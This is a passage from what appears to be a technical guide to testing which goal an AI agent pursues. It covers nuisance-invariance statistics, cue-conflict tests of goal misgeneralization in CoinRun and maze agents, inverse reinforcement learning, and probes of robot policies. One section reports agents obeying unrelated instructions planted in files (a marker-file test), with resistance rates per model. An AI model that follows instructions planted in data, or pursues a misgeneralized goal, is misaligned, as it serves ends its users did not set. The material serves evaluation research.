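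Singh's formula gives smaller sample sizes than Lakens's because it uses 0.84 where Lakens uses 1.28. For the 3-point margin, it gives about 1,240. When the true difference is zero, each one-sided test then has an 80% chance of passing, but the robot has to pass both, and the chance of that is only about 60%.

Pairing the runs is a better way to save effort. If each run on the black floor has a partner on the white floor with the same starting position and the same request, then only the pairs with different results add to the uncertainty. The number of pairs needed is

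n = (z₁ + z₂)² d / m²

where d is the share of pairs that disagree. With unrelated results at 90% success, d is 18%, and the formula gives the same 1,713. If the robot mostly fails from the same difficult starting positions on both floors, d might be 6%, and 571 pairs would be enough.

Choosing the margin takes judgement, and Tomek and colleagues recommend stating it prominently and defending it. A 3-point shift in how often a robot delivers to the wrong room may be negligible if it carries post and far too much if it carries medicine. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points, and all 12 models that scored well enough to compare were equivalent across the two languages. Four of them still had a statistically detectable difference, of up to 4.8 points. A model with a 4.8-point gap would have failed with a 3-point margin.

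Arghal and colleagues may well have enough data to pass such a test, since ten runs on each of 300 mazes make 3,000 runs per condition. Runs on the same maze tend to have similar results, so these provide less information than 3,000 independent runs would. The reported effect sizes are small but standardized, so they don't show by how many percentage points a rotation might lower the success rate. A confidence interval for each difference in success rate would show this.

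### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues also put objects in the maze that looked useful but weren't. In the basic version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in every run. They then removed the door and left the key in place. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

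Both figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. An agent that wanders a little will sometimes cross the key's square by accident, so the 17% should be compared with how often it crosses the same square when the square is empty. The 75% is even harder to interpret, because a move that isn't optimal usually takes the agent away from the goal. If the key is on the opposite side of the agent from the goal, most such moves will also be towards the key. The 75% is also based on few moves, since about 97% of all moves were optimal.

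A third maze had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The percentages correspond to 98 pairs of runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 77%. If the agent would otherwise have chosen each route half the time, this is a clear preference.

But the 50% baseline is an assumption. The agent might have favoured that route even without the key, for example because it tends to try moving right before moving down. The baseline could also be below 50%, because about a quarter of the runs without a key never reached the goal, and some of these may not have got far along either route. Arghal and colleagues ran the same maze without the key, so their records should show how often the agent crossed the key's square when it was empty, which is the right comparison. They report the success rate and accuracy of those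 runs, but not that figure.

They do report that a run with the key and its partner without it shared, on average, 65.6% of the squares that either visited, and they take this as a sign that the key changed the agent's behaviour substantially. The overlap can't show that here, because if the agent chooses each route half the time without a key, half of the pairs will take the same route however strongly the key attracts it. Comparing pairs of runs without a key would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

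The results also don't show that the key made the agent less successful. The agent reached the goal in 70 runs with the key (71.4%) and 74 without it (75.5%). If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval for the difference ranges from about 16 points worse with the key to 8 points better.

The useless key is a nuisance input in the task because, without a door, it affects neither the target nor the best moves. If a door were in the way, the key would be a situational input, since the agent would have to fetch it. But even without a door, the agent may treat the key as a rival goal, something to collect. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions.

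A simpler explanation may be that the model reads the instructions carelessly and treats fetching the key as part of the task. Even for mazes without a door, the instructions describe how keys and doors work and include a sentence, marked as important, about having to pick up the key before opening a door. Repeating the test without that passage, or with the key replaced by an object that the instructions call decoration, would help distinguish the two explanations.

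The length of the detour that the agent will take for the key also indicates how strongly the key attracts it. When the routes are equally short, even a perfect optimizer of the stated goal could take the one with the key every time. The 17% of runs in which the agent went for the key are better evidence of a competing attraction, provided that the key lay off the shortest route. Moving the key two, four and then eight steps away would show how long a detour the agent accepts. So far the attraction looks weak, as the agent left the key alone in 83% of runs and almost always reached the goal.

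### Irrelevant information in office tasks

AgentPerturb, the set of altered office tasks discussed earlier, tests invariance in much messier settings. Xu and colleagues ran ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon contains long jobs that use several software applications. Each model attempted every task once in its original form and once with each of 12 kinds of change. Each change makes information from one of four sources missing, redundant or incorrect.

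All ten models did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. Doing well on the original tasks did not guarantee robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score on APEX-Agents, 88.0, and fell to 47.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3.

Twenty declines out of twenty are hard to explain by chance, but the figures for individual models are imprecise. GLM-5.2 solved 4 of the 25 original Toolathlon tasks and has a relative loss of 55.6%. If it had solved 3, the loss would have been about 41%. Running the original tasks several times would make these figures more precise and show how often a model fails an unchanged task it has solved before.

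These losses are not all failures of nuisance invariance. When information is missing, the agent has to look for it elsewhere or ask the user. When a tool description contains an error, the agent has to find out how the tool actually works. Both changes alter the right actions, so they are situational inputs, and a lower score may mean only that the task has become harder. Only redundant information should leave both the goal and the actions unchanged, because everything the agent needs is still there.

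Redundant information still lowered scores substantially. Xu and colleagues broke the results down by type for the five models with complete scores on both benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, redundant information lowered scores more than missing or incorrect information did. On Toolathlon, missing information lowered them the most, mainly because of the tests that removed details from the user's request.

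Adding useless text hurt more than deleting useful text, which seems odd. One reason may be that some deleted facts were still available elsewhere. In the acquisition task, for example, the buyer's own trading multiple also appeared in a slide deck. Another reason may be that some of the additions were not really irrelevant. Xu and colleagues illustrate useless text with an earlier deployment request left in the user's message after a change of subject, and with an obsolete review procedure kept beside the current one. An agent could reasonably think the old request still applied and carry it out, which makes the request closer to a competing goal than to background noise.

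Extra tools that the task doesn't need come closer to a pure nuisance, and they did little harm in the one model for which Xu and colleagues report the effect separately. Adding fake tools lowered Hunyuan-3-High's score by 4.3 points over 23 tasks, a net increase of one failure. Rewriting a real tool's description to introduce an error lowered its score by 21.1 points over 19 tasks. These samples are too small to show that extra tools are harmless, but the contrast suggests that a false statement about something the agent uses does more harm than irrelevant material it can ignore.

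"Redundant" may also be too broad a category for an agent to be equally robust to everything in it. Xu and colleagues checked whether different changes hurt the same models on the same tasks. The effects of changes of the same type were no more correlated (0.37 on average) than those of changes that shared neither type nor source (0.39), while the effects of changes to the same source were slightly more correlated (0.45). How well an agent handles a rambling request is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles a cluttered list of tools, and a tester has to measure each separately.

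### Lost competence or a different outcome

As with the black floors earlier, a nuisance that lowers success may be impairing the agent or drawing it towards another outcome, and the nuisance shift alone doesn't show which. Suppose the delivery robot, when asked to go to the laboratory, gets there in 97% of runs and ends in the kitchen in 1%. With a poster of food on the wall, it reaches the laboratory in 67%. The nuisance shift is 0.30 whether the additional failures end in the kitchen or with the robot stuck in a corridor.

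Two scores separate the cases. Let n₀ be the plain setting, n₁ the setting with the nuisance, g the goal and r the rival outcome towards which the nuisance might draw the agent:

loss = P(O ∈ T(g) | g, n₀) − P(O ∈ T(g) | g, n₁)

redirection = P(O ∈ T(r) | g, n₁) − P(O ∈ T(r) | g, n₀)

If the share of runs that end in the kitchen rises from 1% to 31%, loss and redirection are both 0.30, and the poster is acting as a goal input. If that share stays at 1%, the loss is still 0.30 but the redirection is zero, and the robot is only impaired. The tester has to name the rival outcome in advance, or use one batch of runs to find it and a fresh batch to measure redirection toward it. Otherwise the most frequent wrong outcome will look like a rival even when the errors are random. The tester can confirm the result by changing the lure. If a poster of books sends the robot to the library, that is strong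 evidence that posters do more than confuse it.

*Caution for the Environment* (2024) similarly counts correct, distracted and invalid actions separately when scoring agents that operate a computer screen. The distinction matters because better perception can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. For example, the model GLM-4v took far fewer invalid actions than the open-source models in the comparison but more distracted ones. It was better at finding something it could click than at choosing what served its goal.

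An agent can also complete its task and follow an unrelated instruction in the same run, which a success rate won't detect. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *No More, No Less*, using agents that type commands into a computer. They removed a necessary piece of information from each of 89 task requests and put it where the agent would naturally come across it, such as in a comment in a file. Next to it they placed an unrelated instruction, for example to create a marker file. A good agent uses the information and ignores the instruction.

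The set-up avoids the weaknesses of the key tests. Following the unrelated instruction leaves a trace, such as a file the agent would have no other reason to create, so the baseline is practically zero. Each inserted text also carries a unique code, so the researchers can check that the text appeared on the agent's screen. They count only runs in which the text appeared, and they score use of the information only on tasks the agent could solve when given the full request.

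GPT-5.5 completed the task in 85% of the runs that qualified, the highest rate of the ten models, but it resisted the unrelated instruction only 27% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 77% and resisted 94% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 75% and resisted 12%. In many runs, the agents completed the user's task and also carried out the unrelated instruction. Loss and redirection need separate scores in such tests because an agent can have high redirection and no loss.

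Mavali and colleagues multiply the two rates, which gives 23% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. The product is low if either rate is low, so an agent can't score well by ignoring everything in its files, which is the easiest way to be invariant. They also tried six defences meant to stop agents from obeying instructions found in files. The defences that suppressed the unrelated instructions often suppressed the necessary information too.

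## Finding which feature is the target when several always occurred together

The tests so far start with an input that the tester suspects carries the goal, usually an instruction. But many agents receive no instruction. Training rewarded them for reaching an object or place with several features that always occurred together. For example, a delivery robot might have learned its job in a building where the post room was always at the end of the corridor and had a red door. Its behavior there can't show whether it heads for the end of the corridor, for red doors or for post rooms, because all three lead to the same spot. A cue-conflict test puts the features in different places and records where the robot goes.

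### Running a cue-conflict test

1. List the features that coincided in training, such as position, colour and shape. Include habits of movement, since the agent may have learned to keep turning right and not to go anywhere in particular.
2. Build scenes in which the features disagree, for instance with a red door halfway along the corridor and a white one at the end.
3. Run the agent from many starting positions and record which candidate it reaches first. Count runs that reach none of them separately, because an agent that has stopped working hasn't chosen anything.
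4. Measure how often the agent reaches each candidate by accident, and correct for it.
5. Swap the roles of the objects, and repeat the test on several separately trained agents.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define when a scene can separate two goals. Let R be the goal that the designers intended, R̃ a rival that goes along with it in training, and V the total reward that a policy π can expect in a scene θ. The scene is non-distinguishing if

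argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ)

which means that every policy that is best for the rival is also best for the intended goal. Training in such scenes never penalizes a robot that perfectly pursues red doors. All other scenes are distinguishing, but a test needs slightly more than that. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the red door and one of them passes through the post room. The scene is distinguishing, because a robot that wants only the red door may miss the post room. But if the robot happens to take the route through the post room, the tester learns nothing. In a good test scene, no best route to one candidate runs through another.

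To correct for accidents, suppose an agent heading for one of two objects touches the other on the way with probability a. If it heads for object A in a share q of runs, it touches A first in a share

p = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)a

and therefore

q = (p − a) / (1 − 2a)

If the accident rate a is 20%, an agent that always heads for A touches it first in only 80% of runs. If the agent touches A first in 74% of runs, it headed for A in 90% of them (q = 0.9). A share well above 80% would put q above 1, which is impossible, so either the accident rate is wrong for these scenes or the agent is avoiding the other object.

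### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of this kind with agents trained by reward. Goal misgeneralization, a term Rohin Shah proposed, happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something its designers didn't intend.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, dodging enemies as skilfully as before.

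An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by chance, so the researchers also calculated how often it would miss an invisible coin. It missed the visible coin slightly less often. The end of the level clearly influenced the agent more, but the coin seems to have had some effect too.

Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels created enough conflicts between the features that the agent ran past the coin far less often. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) describes an earlier version of the experiments, and a commenter on that post put the reduction at about two thirds.

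Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can accept a policy that pursues the rival goal if distinguishing scenes are rare enough. If the total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of training scenes are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the rival goal everywhere loses at most α on average. Training that stops anywhere within ε of the best possible reward can therefore accept such a policy when α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible, but in CoinRun, having 2% of scenes be distinguishing was evidently enough to prevent most of it.

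The kind of conflict between features matters as well as the number of conflicts. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, whereas a randomly placed CoinRun coin can be anywhere.

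Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, but the end has several features too. It is the furthest point to the right, and it has a wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 runs in which it got that far. This rules out the wall as the target. (The network's own estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall, so it was a poor guide to what the agent would do.)

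The remaining candidate, "move right", may not be a target at all. An agent that keeps pressing right and jumping over obstacles will finish at the right-hand end of most levels without steering towards it. To check, a tester could build a level whose end the agent can reach only by first going left. The maze agent already faces a similar test, because the corridors often force it away from the corner before it can reach it. The corner is therefore a better example of a learned target than the end of the CoinRun level.

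Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to tell pursuit of the wrong goal from a breakdown. It compares how well two explanations predict an agent's path: that the agent is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a fixed rule for choosing actions from observations. In tests on scripted paths in a grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent returning to the goal's old position was pursuing a reward, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it came across a memorized route. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization also requires low reward, but they don't specify how low.

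### A yellow gem or a red line

In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could not rely on location. Langosco and colleagues then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, apparently following colour over shape. In the 2021 version, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem, which shows that the gem's shape was not the attraction.

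The 89% figure excludes runs in which the agent could reach the gem only by going through the red line. Langosco and colleagues don't mention excluding runs in which the gem blocked the way to the line. Including those runs would have inflated the gem's share.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated the result by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million runs. They first found that the objects were often missing from the image the agent received. The game draws its mazes at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the image to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent, so a square in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time.

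An agent with no preference would then seem to prefer gems. Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and the agent goes to the visible one if there is only one and otherwise picks at random. It would reach the gem in 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 65% of runs, so the observed 89% should be compared with 65% rather than 50%. It is still well above 65%, so the preference was probably real.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a cleaner version of the test. They used 5-by-5 mazes, drew new objects in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking, and removed dead ends so that neither object could block the way to the other. Reaching either object ended the run. A trained agent took 4 steps on average and a randomly moving one took 96, so the length of a run showed whether the agent was still competent.

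They also measured how often an agent reached an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object in about 20% of runs, so they treated 80% as a full preference. The 20% figure came from one agent in small open mazes, so it doesn't carry over to the larger mazes that Langosco and colleagues used.

### Why the preference was not quite for yellow

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the selection of training mazes. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 mazes. When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study, though several had no preference.

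When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line. This is puzzling if they were looking for yellow, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one.

The explanation lies in how the image reaches the agent. It arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. There is no grid for yellow, which consists of full red and full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from the red grid alone or from the green grid alone. Against a black background, the objects appear as follows:

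| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

A tester may think an agent chooses by color in one test and by shape in another when it relies on the green channel in both. Between a red line and a yellow gem, only the gem shows up in that channel, so the agent goes to the gem and seems to prefer yellow. A green line and a yellow gem show up equally brightly and differ only in shape, so the agent may go to the line as if it cared about shape.

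If this is right, an agent's choice between a red line and a green line should reveal which channel it uses, and so predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this on another 100 agents, trained and tested on black backgrounds. The prediction accounted for just over half of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). The explanation also fits the effect of the original background textures, which were not equally bright in all three channels. Results for red and green lines became much more similar when black backgrounds replaced the textures.

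An R² of 0.56 leaves a lot unexplained, and one experiment went against expectations. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on black, where only the red channel is useful. A yellow line and a red gem are equally bright in that channel, so the agents should have chosen the line for its shape, but about half chose the gem. They leave the reason open, but another of their results suggests one. Some of the same agents chose a red line over a green or blue one in more than 80% of runs, which is a sign of avoidance, perhaps because they treated the other colours as walls. An agent that avoids green might partly avoid yellow too.

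The tester's names for features may therefore not match the distinctions the agent makes. For many agents, the feature that mattered was brightness in one channel, although "colour" and "shape" had seemed to cover the possibilities. A tester can guard against this by listing features from the agent's actual input, after any shrinking or conversion, and by testing several versions of each feature. If Ramanauskas and Şimşek had tested only red lines, they would have confirmed the preference for yellow. Evidence from inside the network can also show which channel an agent uses.

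The dependence on the seed matters just as much. These agents had the same design, training procedure and reward, and nearly all of them performed well in training, yet they chose differently when the features were separated. A cue-conflict result therefore describes only the agent tested, and retraining can change it.

Some differences between agents are very rare. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one in 512 is the true rate, someone who trained 100 agents would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one like it.

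### Ranking many candidates

A choice between two objects can't show whether the agent would have preferred a third. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, made from four colours and six shapes. They ran each agent 100 times in the kind of maze used for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first, or that it had reached neither after 200 steps.

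They then gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the 276 pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. 24 scores could not have predicted erratic choices this well, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between. "Neither" also had a score, which distinguishes an object that attracts the agent from one that only repels it less than the alternative.

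In these tests, shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what the yellow gem suggested. One likely reason is that each square of Brown and Young's mazes was 16 pixels wide, which made the shapes much easier to make out than in the largest of the original mazes. Brown and Young also used a different network.

The result also depended on the particular shape, so there is no general answer to whether such agents follow shape or colour. Brown and Young used all their agents to estimate how strongly each feature influences what an agent learns to pursue. The estimates were 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls. In line with these estimates, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

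Many of the agents had trained on one object and then on another, and they remained attracted to features of the first even if the second lacked them. Brown and Young's model of this process predicted 88% of preferences from an agent's full training history, while a version that used only the last stage predicted 77%. A tester should therefore include features from every stage of training in the list of candidates. Brown and Young trained only one agent per history, so their averages are more reliable than their results for individual agents.

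### How wide is the target?

Even when the tester has found the right feature, the target may be narrower than the tester's description of it. For example, a robot sent to "the kitchen" may always stop just inside the door. It has done what was asked, but "the kitchen doorway" describes where it stops at least as well.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern using a score for how well a goal predicts an agent's actions. The score is the average log probability that the best goal-based model gives to the agent's actions, minus the average under random guessing. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69 and the model gives −0.50, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. With more decisions, the total can be much higher.

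They applied it to a grid of 4 by 10 squares, in which the agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge. The goal covered between one and four squares. For each size, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the optimal policy and scored it twice, once against the official reward and once against the best-fitting reward that a small neural network could find:

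| Squares in the goal | Score, official reward | Score, inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With four squares, the inferred reward fits the policy almost twice as well as the reward for which the policy is optimal. The policy always heads for the nearer part of the goal, so a reward for only those squares predicts its behaviour more precisely. Fewer policies do well on the narrow goal, which makes success on it stronger evidence of aiming. (The one-square row shows a limit of the search. The network should have been able to find the official reward or something better, but its score was lower.)

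The better fit doesn't show that the agent is targeting only the near squares, because an agent targeting the whole region would behave identically from this starting point. A tester can separate the two possibilities by starting the agent beside the far squares or by blocking the near ones. An agent targeting the whole region will stop at the far squares, while one targeting only the near squares will pass them or look for a way round the obstacle. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions could distinguish true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour only in familiar conditions, but they leave this to future work.

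They also point out that if an agent takes instructions, the reward must be allowed to depend on the instruction. Otherwise, a robot that goes wherever it is sent will seem to have no goal.

### Can a test find the goal objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard object to measuring goals at all, because the same behavior fits both broader and narrower goals. They describe a goal as a set of statements that the agent makes true, S = {p₁, …, pₙ}. Adding one more statement gives a narrower goal, S′ = {p₁, …, pₙ₊₁}. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal could be to eat cheese, to eat this particular piece or to eat it now. All of these fit what the mouse did, and an observer can always add another detail.

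Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their method that supports part of this. If the tester chooses the agent's actions as the target, every agent that acts predictably gets the highest possible score. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may not lie wholly inside the agent. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow need not represent cheese.

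Much of this is right, and the agents with the yellow line illustrate it well, but an experiment could answer many of the questions that Rajcic and Søgaard raise. For instance, they ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and whether it would still go if it could only eat the cheese later. A tester can swap the pieces or delay the meal and see what the mouse does. Each experiment distinguishes an S from an S′ that fitted the earlier behaviour equally well.

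The tester can use the results to rank the candidates, even if the results can't prove that one of them is *the* goal. The tester writes down what each candidate predicts for each conflict scene and counts the correct predictions. For an agent that relies on the green channel, "visible in green" will correctly predict more choices than "yellow" or "line". Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

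The ranking covers only the listed candidates, and a new scene can overturn it. Some distinctions will also remain untested, such as whether the mouse would accept cheese from a different dairy. These matter only if the agent will face situations in which the remaining candidates lead to different outcomes. Behavior is harder to interpret when several agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and the tester can't tell what that means without knowing what the other mouse will do.

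### When the right scenes can identify a reward

Rankings raise the question of how many scenes a tester needs. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer it for an idealized case. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour, and a single environment usually leaves many possibilities. Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds:

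- *Representational*: Two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Doubling all the rewards or adding 5 to each of them changes nothing that the agent does, so the difference doesn't matter. A constant reward is a special case. It makes all behaviour equally good, so no observation can rule it out.
- *Experimental*: Two rewards explain the behaviour so far but would lead to different behaviour somewhere else. A well-chosen environment can separate them.

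They give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path to a square x. When several paths are equally short, it takes one that passes through another square, y. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps y is worth a little too. The useless key on one of two equally short routes left the same ambiguity. Moving the walls shows that the agent does seek out y. Another layout shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which indicates how much each is worth to it.

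If the experimenter can freely choose where each action leads, Amin and Singh prove that the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error on a scale from 0 to 1. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state or move to its partner. A single experiment can test all the pairs at once, and each round halves the number of candidates.
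2. Place every other state on the scale between them. In each state s, the agent can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent, at which point R(s) = αR_min + (1 − α)R_max.

For 100 states and an error of 0.01, this takes about 21 experiments, with 7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 to place the rest. Comparing every pair of states would take 4,950 experiments and give only their order.

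Real experimenters have less freedom. They may be able to build walls in a maze but not make an action carry the agent across it. Here, Amin and Singh recommend repeatedly running whichever environment is guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining rewards. They prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. In practice, this means building the scene on which the remaining candidates disagree most.

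They also simulated an agent in a 10-by-10 grid, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many analyses they tried had an error of more than 5. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the problem remains in a method where a human and an agent work together so that the human can clear up the agent's uncertainty. As long as the two share only one environment, several rewards can still explain what the human does.

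Amin and Singh's guarantee of a logarithmic number of experiments rests on assumptions that trained agents often break:

- The agent acts optimally in every environment, including unfamiliar ones. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents did worse than random movement when the objects changed colour, and their choices then revealed little about what they were pursuing.
- The experimenter knows the complete list of states to which the reward could apply. A list that contains "yellow object" but not "visible in the green channel" can lead to a precise but misleading answer.
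- The experimenter can observe what the agent would do in every state. In most tests, only the states along its path are observable, and each run then rules out fewer rewards.
- The reward is not constant, and it stays the same across all the environments.

A goal-conditioned agent breaks the last assumption whenever its goal input changes, so the tester needs a separate series of scenes for each goal.

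## Tracing the target through the agent's internal states

Behavioural tests show which outcome an agent moves towards, but not where the agent holds its target or how it turns an instruction into movements. The vase robot keeps its destination in a memory register, where someone could look it up. A trained neural network has no labelled register, only layers of numbers, called activations, that it computes from its input at each step.

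Researchers therefore look for the target indirectly. The weakest evidence is a map of which inputs the agent gave weight to in its choice, but an agent can give weight to an input that isn't its goal. A probe, a small classifier trained to read the target from the activations, gives stronger evidence, but an agent can carry a readable copy of its instruction that plays no part in its choice. The strongest evidence comes from changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes with them, because only this tests whether the agent uses the information.

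### Which inputs received weight

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an agent's camera image or game screen. One way to make it is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat across the image. The patches that affect the output most appear brightest. Such a map can't separate goal inputs from situational ones. A chair in a delivery robot's path may affect its next movement as much as the destination does, so both could appear bright.

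People also read more into these maps than they contain. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a popular explanation of how trained agents play is that they aim for a tunnel through the bricks. A map with a bright tunnel seems to confirm it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this by mirroring the bricks, so that the tunnel was on the other side. An agent that recognizes tunnels should give the new one similar weight. The brightness did not carry over, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. The original map was therefore poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general. (Whether it aims at them at all is a question about outcomes, and answering it would mean moving the tunnel and recording where the ball goes.)

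Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. They conclude that the maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need counterfactual tests. Those tests should change the game and not just the pixels, because the game could never produce a blurred screen, and the network's reaction to one may mean little.

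For robot policies, Jiang and colleagues measured how much the instruction contributes to the movements. Models like π0.5 process their input as tokens, which are pieces of text or image, and the part that generates movements draws on these tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each input token, the researchers added up the vectors that it contributed across all layers and measured the length of the sum. The instruction's share is the total length for its tokens divided by the total for all tokens:

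| Setting | π0.5 (%) | GR00T N1.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 25.6–27.9 | 18.5–23.4 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (simulated two-armed tasks) | about 1.7 | about 12 |
| Real robot | 9.7 | 13.5 |

Images or readings of the robot's own position had larger shares everywhere. It is tempting to conclude that the policies ignore requests because the instruction's share is small, but there are several problems with this:

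- The length of a vector doesn't show where it points. Requests for milk and for ketchup could contribute equally long vectors that send the arm to different places.
- Picking one of six objects takes less than 3 bits of information, while guiding the arm there takes a continuous supply of visual detail. A perfectly obedient policy might therefore have a small instruction share too, and no such policy was available for comparison.
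- Image and instruction tokens exchange information before the movement module reads them, so part of the instruction's influence may arrive through image tokens.

The share also doesn't track how much the policies depend on their instructions. Random sentences hurt π0.5's performance far more on LIBERO-Goal than on LIBERO-Long, although its instruction share hardly varied across LIBERO. On RoboTwin's standard tasks, where the share was about a fifteenth as large, a random sentence still lowered its success rate by 24 percentage points.

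Attention can also show which part of the image a word is linked to. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which π0.5 then picked up. This is a plausible account of the failure, but one example can't show how common the pattern is. The researchers also don't claim that the misdirected attention caused the mistake.

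### Reading the target with a probe

To train and test a probe, a researcher records an agent's activations in situations where the target is known, fits a classifier to some of the recordings and tests it on the rest. Jiang and colleagues requested six different objects in each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes and averaged the activations over the words of the instruction. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, identified the requested object almost perfectly in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Yet both policies usually reached for the scene's familiar object when the request named another.

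This rules out the policies losing the object's name before they can act on it, at least in the layers the probes covered. But it doesn't show that they understood the request. The instructions were identical except for the object's name, and the probe read the activations at the words of that name. A network that only copied each word from layer to layer would also have scored perfectly. Probing the movement module for the requested object's position would be more informative, because a policy has to work out that position by combining the words with the image.

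Probes could also identify the scene from the instruction's activations, again almost perfectly. This is more surprising, because the text doesn't describe the scene, so visual information must have mixed with the words. Training on the robot tasks seems to have made the mixture more visual. Jiang and colleagues split the activations into 12 components and found that, from the second layer onwards, the scene explained more of the variation in every component after training than before, and the requested object explained less, though its name was still present. This change fits the policies' preference for familiar targets but doesn't prove that it causes the preference.

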